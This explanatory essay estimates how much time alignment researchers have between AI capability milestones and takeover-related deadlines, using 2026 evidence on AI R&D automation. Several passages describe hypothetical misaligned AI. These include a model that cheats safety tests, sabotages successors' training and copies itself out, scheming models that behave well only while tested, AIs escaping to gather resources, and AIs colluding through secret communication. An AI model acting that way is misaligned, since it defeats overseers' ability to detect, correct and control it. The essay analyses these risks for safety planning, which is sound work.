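# How much time alignment researchers have between an AI capability milestone and the point when a solution is needed

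## The question and the capability milestones it starts from

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the companies building the most capable systems do not yet have a reliable method for this. People have so far contained the failures of present systems, though in 2026 these included AI agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Alignment researchers worry more about later systems, and above all about a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own irreversibly disempower humanity. A takeover-capable AI is one that could bring this about if it tried, given the safeguards then in place. Work meant to prevent a takeover has to be finished and in use before such a system has an opportunity to attempt one.

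Some alignment research cannot start, or goes very slowly, until AI reaches a certain level of capability. For example, studying how a system hides its intentions requires a system that can hide them. Other problems may be too large for human researchers alone, so many plans rely on AI to do much of the research. The question is how much time researchers will have between when AI becomes capable enough to study or to help and when the solution is needed.

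A feedback loop could make that time short. AI companies use their current models in the research and engineering that produce the next ones, a practice known as AI R&D automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn yields a more capable model. If every stage is strong enough, each round takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed stock of computing power. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Davidson considers it far from certain, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage could limit how much the extra labour adds to the total effort.

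Suppose a laboratory finishes training a new model on 1 July 2026. One of its researchers studies whether models behave well only while someone is watching. An experiment used to take her two weeks, most of it spent on code. Now she describes the experiment in the morning, and by evening the model has written the code, run the tests on a smaller model and drafted the results. The team that trains the laboratory's models also uses the new model, so its next models will arrive sooner. Suppose one of them, due to start work inside the laboratory on 1 January 2028, will be takeover-capable. The researcher needs a working test for hidden misbehaviour by then, which gives her eighteen months of calendar time. The new model lets her do more in each month, but it has also brought her deadline forward by speeding up the training team.

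### The research window

The eighteen months in this story are a research window: the interval between a stated capability milestone and a stated task deadline. A capability milestone is a level of AI ability whose arrival starts the count. A task deadline is the latest moment at which a given safety task must be solved and in use to avert the catastrophe it guards against. With M for the date of the milestone and D for the deadline, the window W is

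W = D − M.

The researcher's window runs from M, 1 July 2026, to D, 1 January 2028. W can also be negative. If her laboratory had needed the test in March 2026, the deadline would have fallen four months before the milestone, and people would have had to build the test without the new model's help. W excludes work done before M, so a short window is less worrying if the task is nearly finished by then.

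The research window is easy to confuse with an AI timeline, a better-known quantity that runs from today to the arrival of some capability. A timeline gives a date for M but doesn't cover what follows. After reviewing new evidence from late 2026, described later in this section, Davidson updated strongly towards an early date for full AI R&D automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. Someone who accepts both updates will expect M a good deal earlier but will have learned much less about the length of W.

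The other quantity is takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured it as the calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. He called a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave humanity time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, whereas a fast one would be over before anyone could react. The time available for alignment research may start before Bostrom's interval does, because a model can be very useful in research while it is still worse than people at many things. It may also end earlier, because an AI might not need superintelligence to take over. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence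 Research Institute, proposes measuring the interval by the alignment work people can do in it instead of by calendar time, since a few days would be a long time if tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective.

### Four places to start the clock

Writers on the subject measure the available time from different milestones, often without saying so. Four matter most here, and they come in rough order of capability.

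The lowest milestone is what the AI 2040 roadmap calls initial transformative AI, which is roughly AI that speeds up AI research labour three times. The roadmap is a plan for a safety-minded company with a lead of one to twelve months, measured from when it stops improving its models to when a competitor overtakes it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a tenfold labour speed-up is as if each researcher could think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster. This is a larger gain than giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. Likewise, a laboratory that tripled its staff would gain less than one whose researchers each worked three times faster. The roadmap assumes that systems below this level are too weak either to pose a major danger of their own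 or to transform safety research. Around this level, scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals, becomes a serious possibility, and AI becomes very useful as a research worker. Alignment researchers therefore gain labour and a realistic system to study at about the same time.

The next milestone is the automated coder, a term that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses for an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The gain is mostly in coding labour. Building experiments is no longer the slow part of research, but people still decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. This greatly speeds up research that was held up by a shortage of engineers, but barely helps where researchers still need an idea.

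Full AI R&D automation requires AI that can do all the research and engineering behind more capable AI, including choosing the direction. The milestone concerns ability, so a company may reach it and still keep people in charge. Pistillo and colleagues instead track how much authority companies actually give to AI. They divide that authority into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and count the transfer as complete when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. They expect ability and authority to stay close together, because a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Each step that people keep holds the process back more as the other steps get faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. At this milestone, alignment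 researchers gain help with research judgement as well as with carrying out the work, provided that judgement about making AI more capable carries over to making it safe. They can also study a system that could shape how its successor is trained and tested, and much of their concern is about systems that can do this.

The highest of the four milestones is minimum handoff capability (Min-H), the lowest level of general capability at which AIs, if they were also aligned, could take over running AI development and the safety work on their successors. An AI can reach this level and still be thoroughly untrustworthy. It must at least be able to automate AI R&D and the continuing technical safety work, if necessary after some narrow further training. How far this lies above full AI R&D automation depends on what AIs turn out to be bad at. If they are weak at conceptual research whose results are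 hard to check, they may already be speeding up AI R&D enormously by the time they are good enough for the safety work. At this milestone, researchers have the actual system they would need to trust. If they can align it and show that they have, they can leave the alignment of all later systems to it.

The window can be several times longer or shorter depending on which of these four milestones it starts from. The table below uses the same imaginary laboratory and deadline of 1 January 2028, with invented arrival dates for the other milestones.

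| Milestone | Arrival in the example | Window to 1 January 2028, in calendar time | What researchers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial transformative AI | 1 July 2026 | 18 months | Labour and a first realistic system to study |
| Automated coder | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | Mostly labour, for engineering |
| Full AI R&D automation | 1 July 2027 | 6 months | Labour with research judgement, and a system able to shape its successor |
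| Minimum handoff capability | 1 October 2027 | 3 months | The system they would have to trust |

Two people who believe every date in this table can still give different estimates of how long researchers will have, such as a year and a half or three months, because they start counting from different milestones. The estimate for a given task should start from the milestone that the task needs before it can begin. Work on the test for hidden misbehaviour could begin with the first model that is able to scheme. Checking whether an AI is fit to run safety research on its own needs something close to the fourth milestone.

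### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct measure of progress up this ladder. It has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so it is assessing itself with its own product. Biased ratings are a less likely explanation for the steep rise than for the exact level, though some of the rise would also appear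 if the ratings became more generous between February and August.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Its claim to have reached the goal also rests on its own measurements. By November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. They warn that such ratios measure the quantity of work, and that nobody knows how quantity relates to research progress.

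The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly fifteen employees. The blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the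 current acceleration to AI.

These numbers describe the pace of progress, whereas the lowest milestone concerns the speed of labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows how to get from one to the other. Capability grows with training compute and with better algorithms. If the growth of compute has not sped up and overall progress has doubled, then algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes a simple production function in which the two weigh equally:

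rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½.

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra widens her range for the desired speed-up to 2 to 3 times, which requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, and her final guess is about 10 times. The amount of labour needed for a given speed-up is very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that a fivefold labour speed-up is enough to double overall progress. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eightfold, and argues against an earlier Anthropic estimate that implies roughly fortyfold.

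All of these figures are above three. If METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, Anthropic has already passed the roadmap's first milestone. The conclusion is weaker at the low end of METR's range. Replacing 2 with 1.3 in Cotra's steps gives a labour speed-up of roughly 2 to 2.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The low end is plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks which are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

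Other measurements of labour are inconclusive. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. Kwa (2026), also of METR, began from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive if standard economic assumptions hold and the code is as good as before, but some of his colleagues reject this conclusion. In METR's small trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models to help them make a training script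 run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial does not show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

The higher milestones had not yet been reached. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged in November 2026, but people directed and approved the work, and an automated coder would have to manage without the coding staff. Models were weaker still at judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks.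 He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts imply. His argument bears mainly on how soon the later milestones will come, because AI could triple the speed of research labour through many short tasks, with a person in charge of each.

### Late recognition

Unlike the milestones in the example, real ones do not arrive on known dates. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI R&D automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's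 findings and judged that it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress, but anyone measuring time from this milestone has to choose which one to use.

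Measurements of AI progress lag behind the progress itself. The clearest evidence of faster progress is a series of better models, which exists only after the company has trained and tested them. Anthropic's published estimate of its own acceleration was at least 1.5 times in September and 1.7 times in a later release, and METR's figure was 1.9 after it included models that nobody outside the company could use. Three of those models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In May, METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic improve the staff surveys it had relied on and report evidence that would give an earlier signal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also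 getting harder to measure as they improve.

Company-wide averages can also hide a milestone. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may still play a small part in most of a company's research while AI already leads every task in one line of it. A loop of AI improving AI could be running in that line while the company-wide figure is still 26%.

Secrecy adds a further delay for everyone outside the developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

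METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of the delay, R, between a milestone's arrival and its recognition. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. It published this view on 5 November, almost four months later. Researchers who wait for confirmation before they reorganise their work have D − M − R left. In the example, the window after full AI R&D automation lasts six calendar months, from 1 July 2027 to 1 January 2028, so a four-month delay would leave them two.

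## When a solution is needed

A research window closes at its task deadline, which can be as hard to date as the milestone that opens the window. The day when AI becomes able to take over is not a suitable deadline for all alignment research, because a model could do irreparable damage inside a laboratory before then, and the takeover could come from a company that never adopted the solution. Four events can set a deadline, and each makes different work urgent.

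### Four events that set a deadline

The earliest deadline is usually the first internal use of a dangerous model. A model that works on its own company's research can do lasting harm even if it cannot yet overpower anyone. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reassesses arguments made in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter on it imagines a model that cheats on its safety tests until the company starts using it, then tampers with all later training runs in ways that are very hard to detect and copies itself out of the company. To prevent this, the company needs a test for hidden misbehaviour, close monitoring and strong security on the day the model starts work. It may have little time to catch up afterwards. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that less than a year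 separates a world where AI is involved only in research from one where it controls everything.

Most people take the deadline to be the arrival of the first AI capable of taking over. Until then, a misaligned AI that tries to take over will fail. After that, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) explains in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, avoiding disaster depends on the AI's motives, because it is no longer too weak to succeed. People therefore need a way to give it motives that rule out an attempt. Carlsmith adds that they may not know when such an AI has arrived.

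Handoff differs from both because the developer chooses the date. Once AI systems run AI development and the safety work on their successors, people may be unable to notice or correct a flaw. Even AIs that don't want power could do careless safety work that looks sound, and its flaws would affect every later generation. Before handoff, people therefore need good evidence that the AIs are both well-intentioned and competent at safety research. A developer that lacks this evidence can postpone handoff, but its progress will be slower.

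A careful company may keep a dangerous model locked away until it has solved alignment, but a less careful competitor will eventually reach the same capability and release its own model, which could then take over. To prevent this, either the solution has to reach the competitor in time or the careful company has to find another defence. The deadline depends on how far ahead the careful company is. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers only postpones this deadline, because weaker and weaker groups become able to build such a model as computing power spreads and algorithms improve, unless progress in both stops worldwide.

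The table adds these four events to the example of the imaginary laboratory, again with invented dates.

| Event | Date in the example | Failure to prevent | Work due by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use of a dangerous model | 1 July 2027 | The model corrupts its successors or escapes | Tests for hidden misbehaviour, monitoring, security |
| First takeover-capable AI | 1 January 2028 | That AI takes over | Alignment of that AI |
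| Handoff | 1 April 2028 | Flaws become permanent as AIs train their successors | Evidence that the AIs are trustworthy and competent |
| A less careful competitor reaches takeover-capable AI | 1 July 2028 | The competitor's AI takes over | A solution that the competitor adopts, or a defence against its AI |

The researcher's test for hidden misbehaviour was due on 1 January 2028, eighteen months after her window opened on 1 July 2026. But the 1 July 2027 model can already train its successors. If it might sabotage them, the test is due six months earlier, which shortens her window to twelve months.

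### The point of no return

Even the earliest of these dates may be too late. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) discusses career plans, which are of little use if they pay off only after a takeover. Kokotajlo argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. This could come before AIs have firm political control and a monopoly on violence, which is how people tend to picture a takeover, and years before obvious signs of change such as a world economy that doubles in four years.

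In one of his three examples, a laboratory has a superhuman AI that it keeps contained, and nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own and will release it unaligned, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only thing strong enough to oppose the released AI is the first laboratory's AI, which is also unaligned. AI might take years to take over, but nobody can prevent it any more.

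In another example, the AIs are weak and narrow but spread throughout the economy, and capabilities are improving much faster than alignment. So much money is at stake that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. The research or political organizing needed to happen earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the community of people working on AI risk may have fallen apart or become worse at finding good plans.

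These cases are imaginary, and Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how likely they are, but they show that a task can have an earlier deadline than the technology alone would suggest. An alignment method is useless if nobody in power will adopt it, so it has to arrive while someone can still get it adopted. The point of no return also depends on who is trying to influence the outcome and what they can do. In the case of the contained AI, researchers who can only argue with the other developers have run out of time, while a government that could shut down those developers' data centres might still have months.

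### From an idea to a safeguard in use

A solution has to be in use by the deadline, so someone must have thought of it earlier. If L is the implementation lag, the calendar time from the idea to a working safeguard, then the latest date for the idea is

D − L.

Suppose the laboratory's July 2027 model turns out to be harmless, so the researcher's test is due on 1 January 2028 after all. She works backwards from that date, using invented durations, and gets the following schedule.

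| Step | Calendar time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and retrain the new model if it fails the test | 2 months | 1 November 2027 |
| Try out the test on models trained to misbehave in secret | 3 months | 1 August 2027 |
| Turn the prototype into a tool that works on the largest models | 2 months | 1 June 2027 |
| Persuade the company and obtain computing power | 1 month | 1 May 2027 |

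The lag is eight months, so she has only the first ten months of her eighteen-month window, until 1 May 2027, to come up with the idea. Projects also tend to overrun. If every step takes 50% longer, the lag is twelve months and the idea is due on 1 January 2027. The deadline is also uncertain. If it is equally likely to fall before or after 1 January 2028, a test that is ready on that day has a 50% chance of being too late. A cautious laboratory would aim for an earlier date, by which there is only a small chance that the dangerous model has arrived.

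A later deadline can leave less time for the idea. Suppose it takes another nine months to get the test into use at the competitor, because the laboratory has to publish it, win over the competitor's managers and adapt it to different models. The competitor's deadline is 1 July 2028, six months after the laboratory's own. But the lag is now seventeen months, so the idea is due on 1 February 2027, three months earlier than before.

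### The first critical try

A laboratory can repeat most of the steps in that schedule if they go wrong, but it can't repeat its first encounter with a takeover-capable AI. Yudkowsky's argument of 2022 is that alignment must therefore work on the "first critical try". It has five premises:

1. At some point people will run an AI that could kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned, the mistake is fatal and nobody gets to correct it.
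3. All evidence from failures must therefore come from systems too weak to succeed.
4. More capable systems have options that weaker ones lacked. Some problems appear only at the higher level, or come back there after an earlier fix, so a method that worked on weak systems may fail on strong ones.
5. People can't stay below the dangerous level for long, because someone else will go past it.

The method therefore has to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody could safely test it. Yudkowsky thinks it will almost certainly fail with present techniques.

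Carlsmith thinks people might be able to keep premise 1 from coming true for any single AI. If it does come true, the next two premises follow almost by definition, but failure may still be unlikely. For example, anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try that depends on the water not being poisonous, but this is no cause for worry because the water is almost certainly safe. People have also succeeded at very complex things on the first try, such as the moon landing, by learning enough from similar attempts with lower stakes. The argument therefore rests mainly on premise 4, that safe trials with weaker AI won't be similar enough to the critical try.

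Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can already experiment on toy models of alignment failures, and they have standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI. They can also study deception in advance. Failing to solve it will keep other problems hidden, but they will have lost anyway, and if they do solve it, they can go on to study those problems. Christiano thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. A company can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to act on the failures it sees until it is too late.

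Yudkowsky (2026) restates his case in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with examples from engineering and war. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but they could not reproduce those eleven months in a vacuum chamber on Earth. In the discussion of the essay, one of Yudkowsky's defenders says he has always meant that people won't learn enough, and that critics keep answering as if he had said they won't learn anything. Another participant replies that the disagreement is then about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI carries over, and that the essay's arguments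 can't settle this.

The second participant is right about the examples. Yudkowsky picked projects that failed, and even one of those, the Viking 1 lander, worked on Mars for six years before an error ended its mission. But space probes may be too hopeful a comparison, because a scheming AI, unlike a probe, might behave well in tests in order to get deployed. Carlsmith considers it particularly important whether AIs will actively work against attempts to learn about their motives.

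How much carries over depends partly on how capability rises. If a laboratory's current model is too weak to scheme and its next one can take over, researchers will have seen the most important failures only in artificial imitations. Christiano's reply would still be true, but it would help very little, because the lessons would come from a very different kind of system. The first realistic system to study would also arrive at the deadline, leaving a research window of about zero. Christiano considers such a jump very unlikely because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back its abilities. He therefore expects slightly less capable systems to show what they can do first.

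Suppose that capability rises gradually, and that models start to scheme two years before one of them could succeed. If each round of training, testing and repair takes four months, researchers get six rounds in that time. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that the techniques used to align GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to manage the small step from each version to the next.

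A gradual rise in capability favours Christiano's view, but a small increase in capability can still make models much more dangerous. The commenter who imagined the cheating model suggests that danger stays flat as capability grows, then rises once capability passes a certain point. Models just below and just above that point are almost equally capable, but only those above it could win. A scheming model that had behaved well because it would have lost then has a reason to stop behaving well. The gradual rise therefore helps most if researchers have eliminated scheming by that point, and much less if they have only taught models to hide it.

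The chance of success also depends on whether all the safeguards have to work or just one. Suppose three safeguards worked on weaker models, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of still working on the first model capable of takeover. If all three are needed, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The second figure is probably too optimistic, since an AI that can get around one safeguard may well be able to get around the others.

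Success on the first critical try doesn't end the danger. Carlsmith points out that people might then build an even more powerful AI, which would be another critical try. If each of twenty successive systems independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To keep the total risk low, the risk has to shrink from one system to the next, for instance because aligned AIs make their successors safer.

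### When the deadline comes before the milestone

A window that looks positive can be negative once implementation lag is included. Suppose the imaginary laboratory plans to wait for full AI R&D automation on 1 July 2027 and then have the AI invent a way to align the takeover-capable model of 1 January 2028. The window is six months of calendar time. If the new method takes eight months to put into use, the laboratory needs it by 1 May 2027, two months before the AI that is supposed to invent it is available.

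Other windows are negative even before subtracting a lag. A company needs a test for sabotage when the first model capable of sabotage starts work, but the most realistic way to develop the test is to study such a model for some months. Yudkowsky's argument implies that some of the hardest alignment problems have windows of zero or less, because they first appear in a system where an alignment failure would be catastrophic.

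When the window is negative, researchers can still try to produce the problem deliberately in a weaker model, though they then have to guess correctly what the problem will look like. They can also look for an easier task that guards against the same failure. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes that developers concentrate on catching and fixing misalignment, which may be possible even if they can't solve alignment. Their top priority would be safeguards that let them change course after building or deploying a misaligned model. Developers need these safeguards early, but a full solution could come later.

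The danger is that an error disables the means of correcting it. The Viking 1 lander, for example, could receive new software from Earth by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to make its battery last longer and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They lost contact with the lander and were never able to send a correction. A misaligned AI might disable the means of correcting it on purpose.

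### When influence fades gradually

People may also lose their influence without any single decisive event. Kokotajlo allows that the loss could happen gradually over several years and may have already begun. Carlsmith describes one way this could happen. An AI escapes from a company and begins to copy itself and gather resources on servers in one country. Later, another AI does the same elsewhere, without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people fail to contain it, they could end up powerless even though no AI could have taken over alone. A slower pace helps because people who have six months between escapes may deal with one before the next begins, but they probably won't if they have only a few days.

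If people lose influence gradually, the deadline depends on how much they want to have left. Suppose a safety measure would remove half of the risk if people began using it at the start of 2028, a quarter at the start of 2029, an eighth at the start of 2030, and so on. Someone who wants to remove at least a quarter of the risk has until the start of 2029, while someone who agrees on these facts but would settle for a tenth has until some time in 2030. In such a case, saying that each year of delay halves the benefit is more informative than naming a date.

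### How safeguards move a deadline

Better defences in the wider world raise the level of capability an AI needs to take over, so they can move the deadline later even if AI progress continues at the same speed. Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no single AI is ever able to take over, which would require them to keep power spread widely enough and keep improving their defences. Christiano expects aligned AIs to help by demonstrating how dangerous unaligned AI is and by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

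Better defences against an AI takeover delay the deadline for a solution, but the delay is shorter when AI progresses faster. Suppose AI gains two points of capability per month on an invented scale, and better defences raise the level needed for a takeover by twelve points. The deadline then comes six months later. If AI gains four points per month, the same defences delay it by only three months. To delay the deadline indefinitely, people would have to keep improving the defences as fast as AI improves.

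People would probably need other AIs to defend against very capable AI. As Carlsmith points out, it might take a superintelligent AI to defend a computer network against a superintelligent hacker. But if AIs provide most of the defence, they may be able to take over by acting together, even though none could do it alone. People could try to keep them from communicating in secret, but Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent AIs. Preventing secret communication also wouldn't stop several AIs from seizing power at about the same time without coordinating, for instance because a war has weakened everyone or one AI's attempt encourages the rest. People can reduce their dependence on AI agents to some extent by using tools whose properties they can verify and AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own.

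Defences in the wider world postpone some deadlines more than others. They make a takeover harder for any AI, including one that a careless competitor releases, but they do little against a model that secretly corrupts the training of its successors. The developer of such a model still needs tests and monitoring in place by the day it is put to work.

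## Calendar time, subjective time and effective research time

Two laboratories could have the same amount of calendar time for research and get very different amounts of alignment work done. This is why Vojtech Kovarik, in *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, wants to measure takeoff by alignment work instead of calendar time. He imagines that people create human-level AI by simulating human beings in virtual environments, and that the simulated people stay as well disposed towards humanity as the originals. Humanity would then in effect be living faster. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only a few calendar days, yet people could keep it fully under control, because the simulated ones would have had much longer to think.

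As rough examples of how to measure this work, Kovarik suggests the total economic output of humans over the takeoff and the number of AI safety papers that appear during it. Neither measure is adequate as it stands, because most economic output has nothing to do with alignment and an AI could write thousands of papers without solving anything.

A reader objected that nobody can measure how much alignment work will be available or how much is required. The reader argued that the available work will fluctuate because people can organise more in a crisis than they expect, as they did in the Second World War, and concluded that people should simply want more calendar time.

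The point about the work required is correct, but it applies equally to calendar time. Someone who knows that a window lasts six calendar months still doesn't know whether that is enough. The point about the work available is a reason to give wide ranges. Comparing plans also takes less information than estimating totals. If one plan produces twice as much alignment research as another in the same six calendar months, it has the advantage however much work alignment turns out to need.

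In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen considers takeoff speed an unclear concept. He thinks people can too easily use it to bring in unstated assumptions, such as that alignment is much easier in a slow takeoff, and he prefers claims about named milestones. A measure of research can also fit this preference if it covers the interval from a stated milestone to a stated deadline.

### Three clocks

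In the imaginary laboratory's example, six months of calendar time pass between full AI R&D automation (M) and the first takeover-capable AI (D).

Subjective time belongs to a particular worker. If a worker thinks v(t) times as fast as a human at time t, its subjective time is

T = ∫ v(t) dt, from M to D.

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human throughout these six months gets 25 subjective years. A human researcher works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI that never rests also has about four times as many working hours in each subjective year. Running a second copy adds another worker with the same 25 years, but doesn't lengthen the subjective time.

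Effective research time measures progress. It needs a fixed human research community for comparison, such as the alignment researchers of mid-2026 working without AI. If the actual field, people and AIs together, makes progress s(t) times as fast as that community would, then

E = ∫ s(t) dt, from M to D.

The factor s is the alignment speed-up. An E of five years means that the field makes as much progress in the window as the comparison community would make in five calendar years. E therefore depends on which community is chosen, and the same progress amounts to half as many years if that community is twice as productive.

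Neither calendar time nor subjective time determines effective research time. The AI's 25 subjective years could produce no effective research time if it spends them on a mistaken approach, or if it is misaligned and sabotages the work. They could also produce more than 25 years of effective research time if thousands of copies divide up a task that splits easily.

### From faster thinking to faster research

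Even an honest and competent AI will usually speed up research by less than it speeds up thinking, because some of the work still runs at the old pace. For example, a project might take a human team 100 calendar days, of which AI can take over 90. People spend the other 10 deciding what to test and judging the results. If the AI does its part 50 times faster, that part shrinks from 90 days to 1.8. The whole project then takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster than before.

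In general, if AI automates a share a of the work and does it k times faster, then

s = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 10 in the example. Making the AI ten times faster again, with k = 500, raises s only from 8.5 to 9.8. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90%, with k still at 50, raises s to about 34. In the laboratory's window of six calendar months, a speed-up of 8.5 gives 4.2 effective years, compared with the AI's 25 subjective years.

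The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, and that automation creates no new work for people. The last assumption is doubtful for alignment. If people need five extra days per project to check the AI's results, the speed-up drops from 8.5 to 6. Time an experiment spends waiting for computing power also belongs to the part that stays slow, even though no person is involved.

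The value of human skill depends on how people and AIs work together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive model, direct human research matters little once AI can do so much of it. In the multiplicative model, human experts manage AIs much as a professor manages graduate students, and their ability to direct the AIs and judge the results limits progress. People with a better understanding therefore get more out of every AI. The 100-day project fits the multiplicative model. Doubling the speed of human decisions would raise the speed-up from 8.5 to 14.7, while doubling the AI's speed would raise it only to 9.2.

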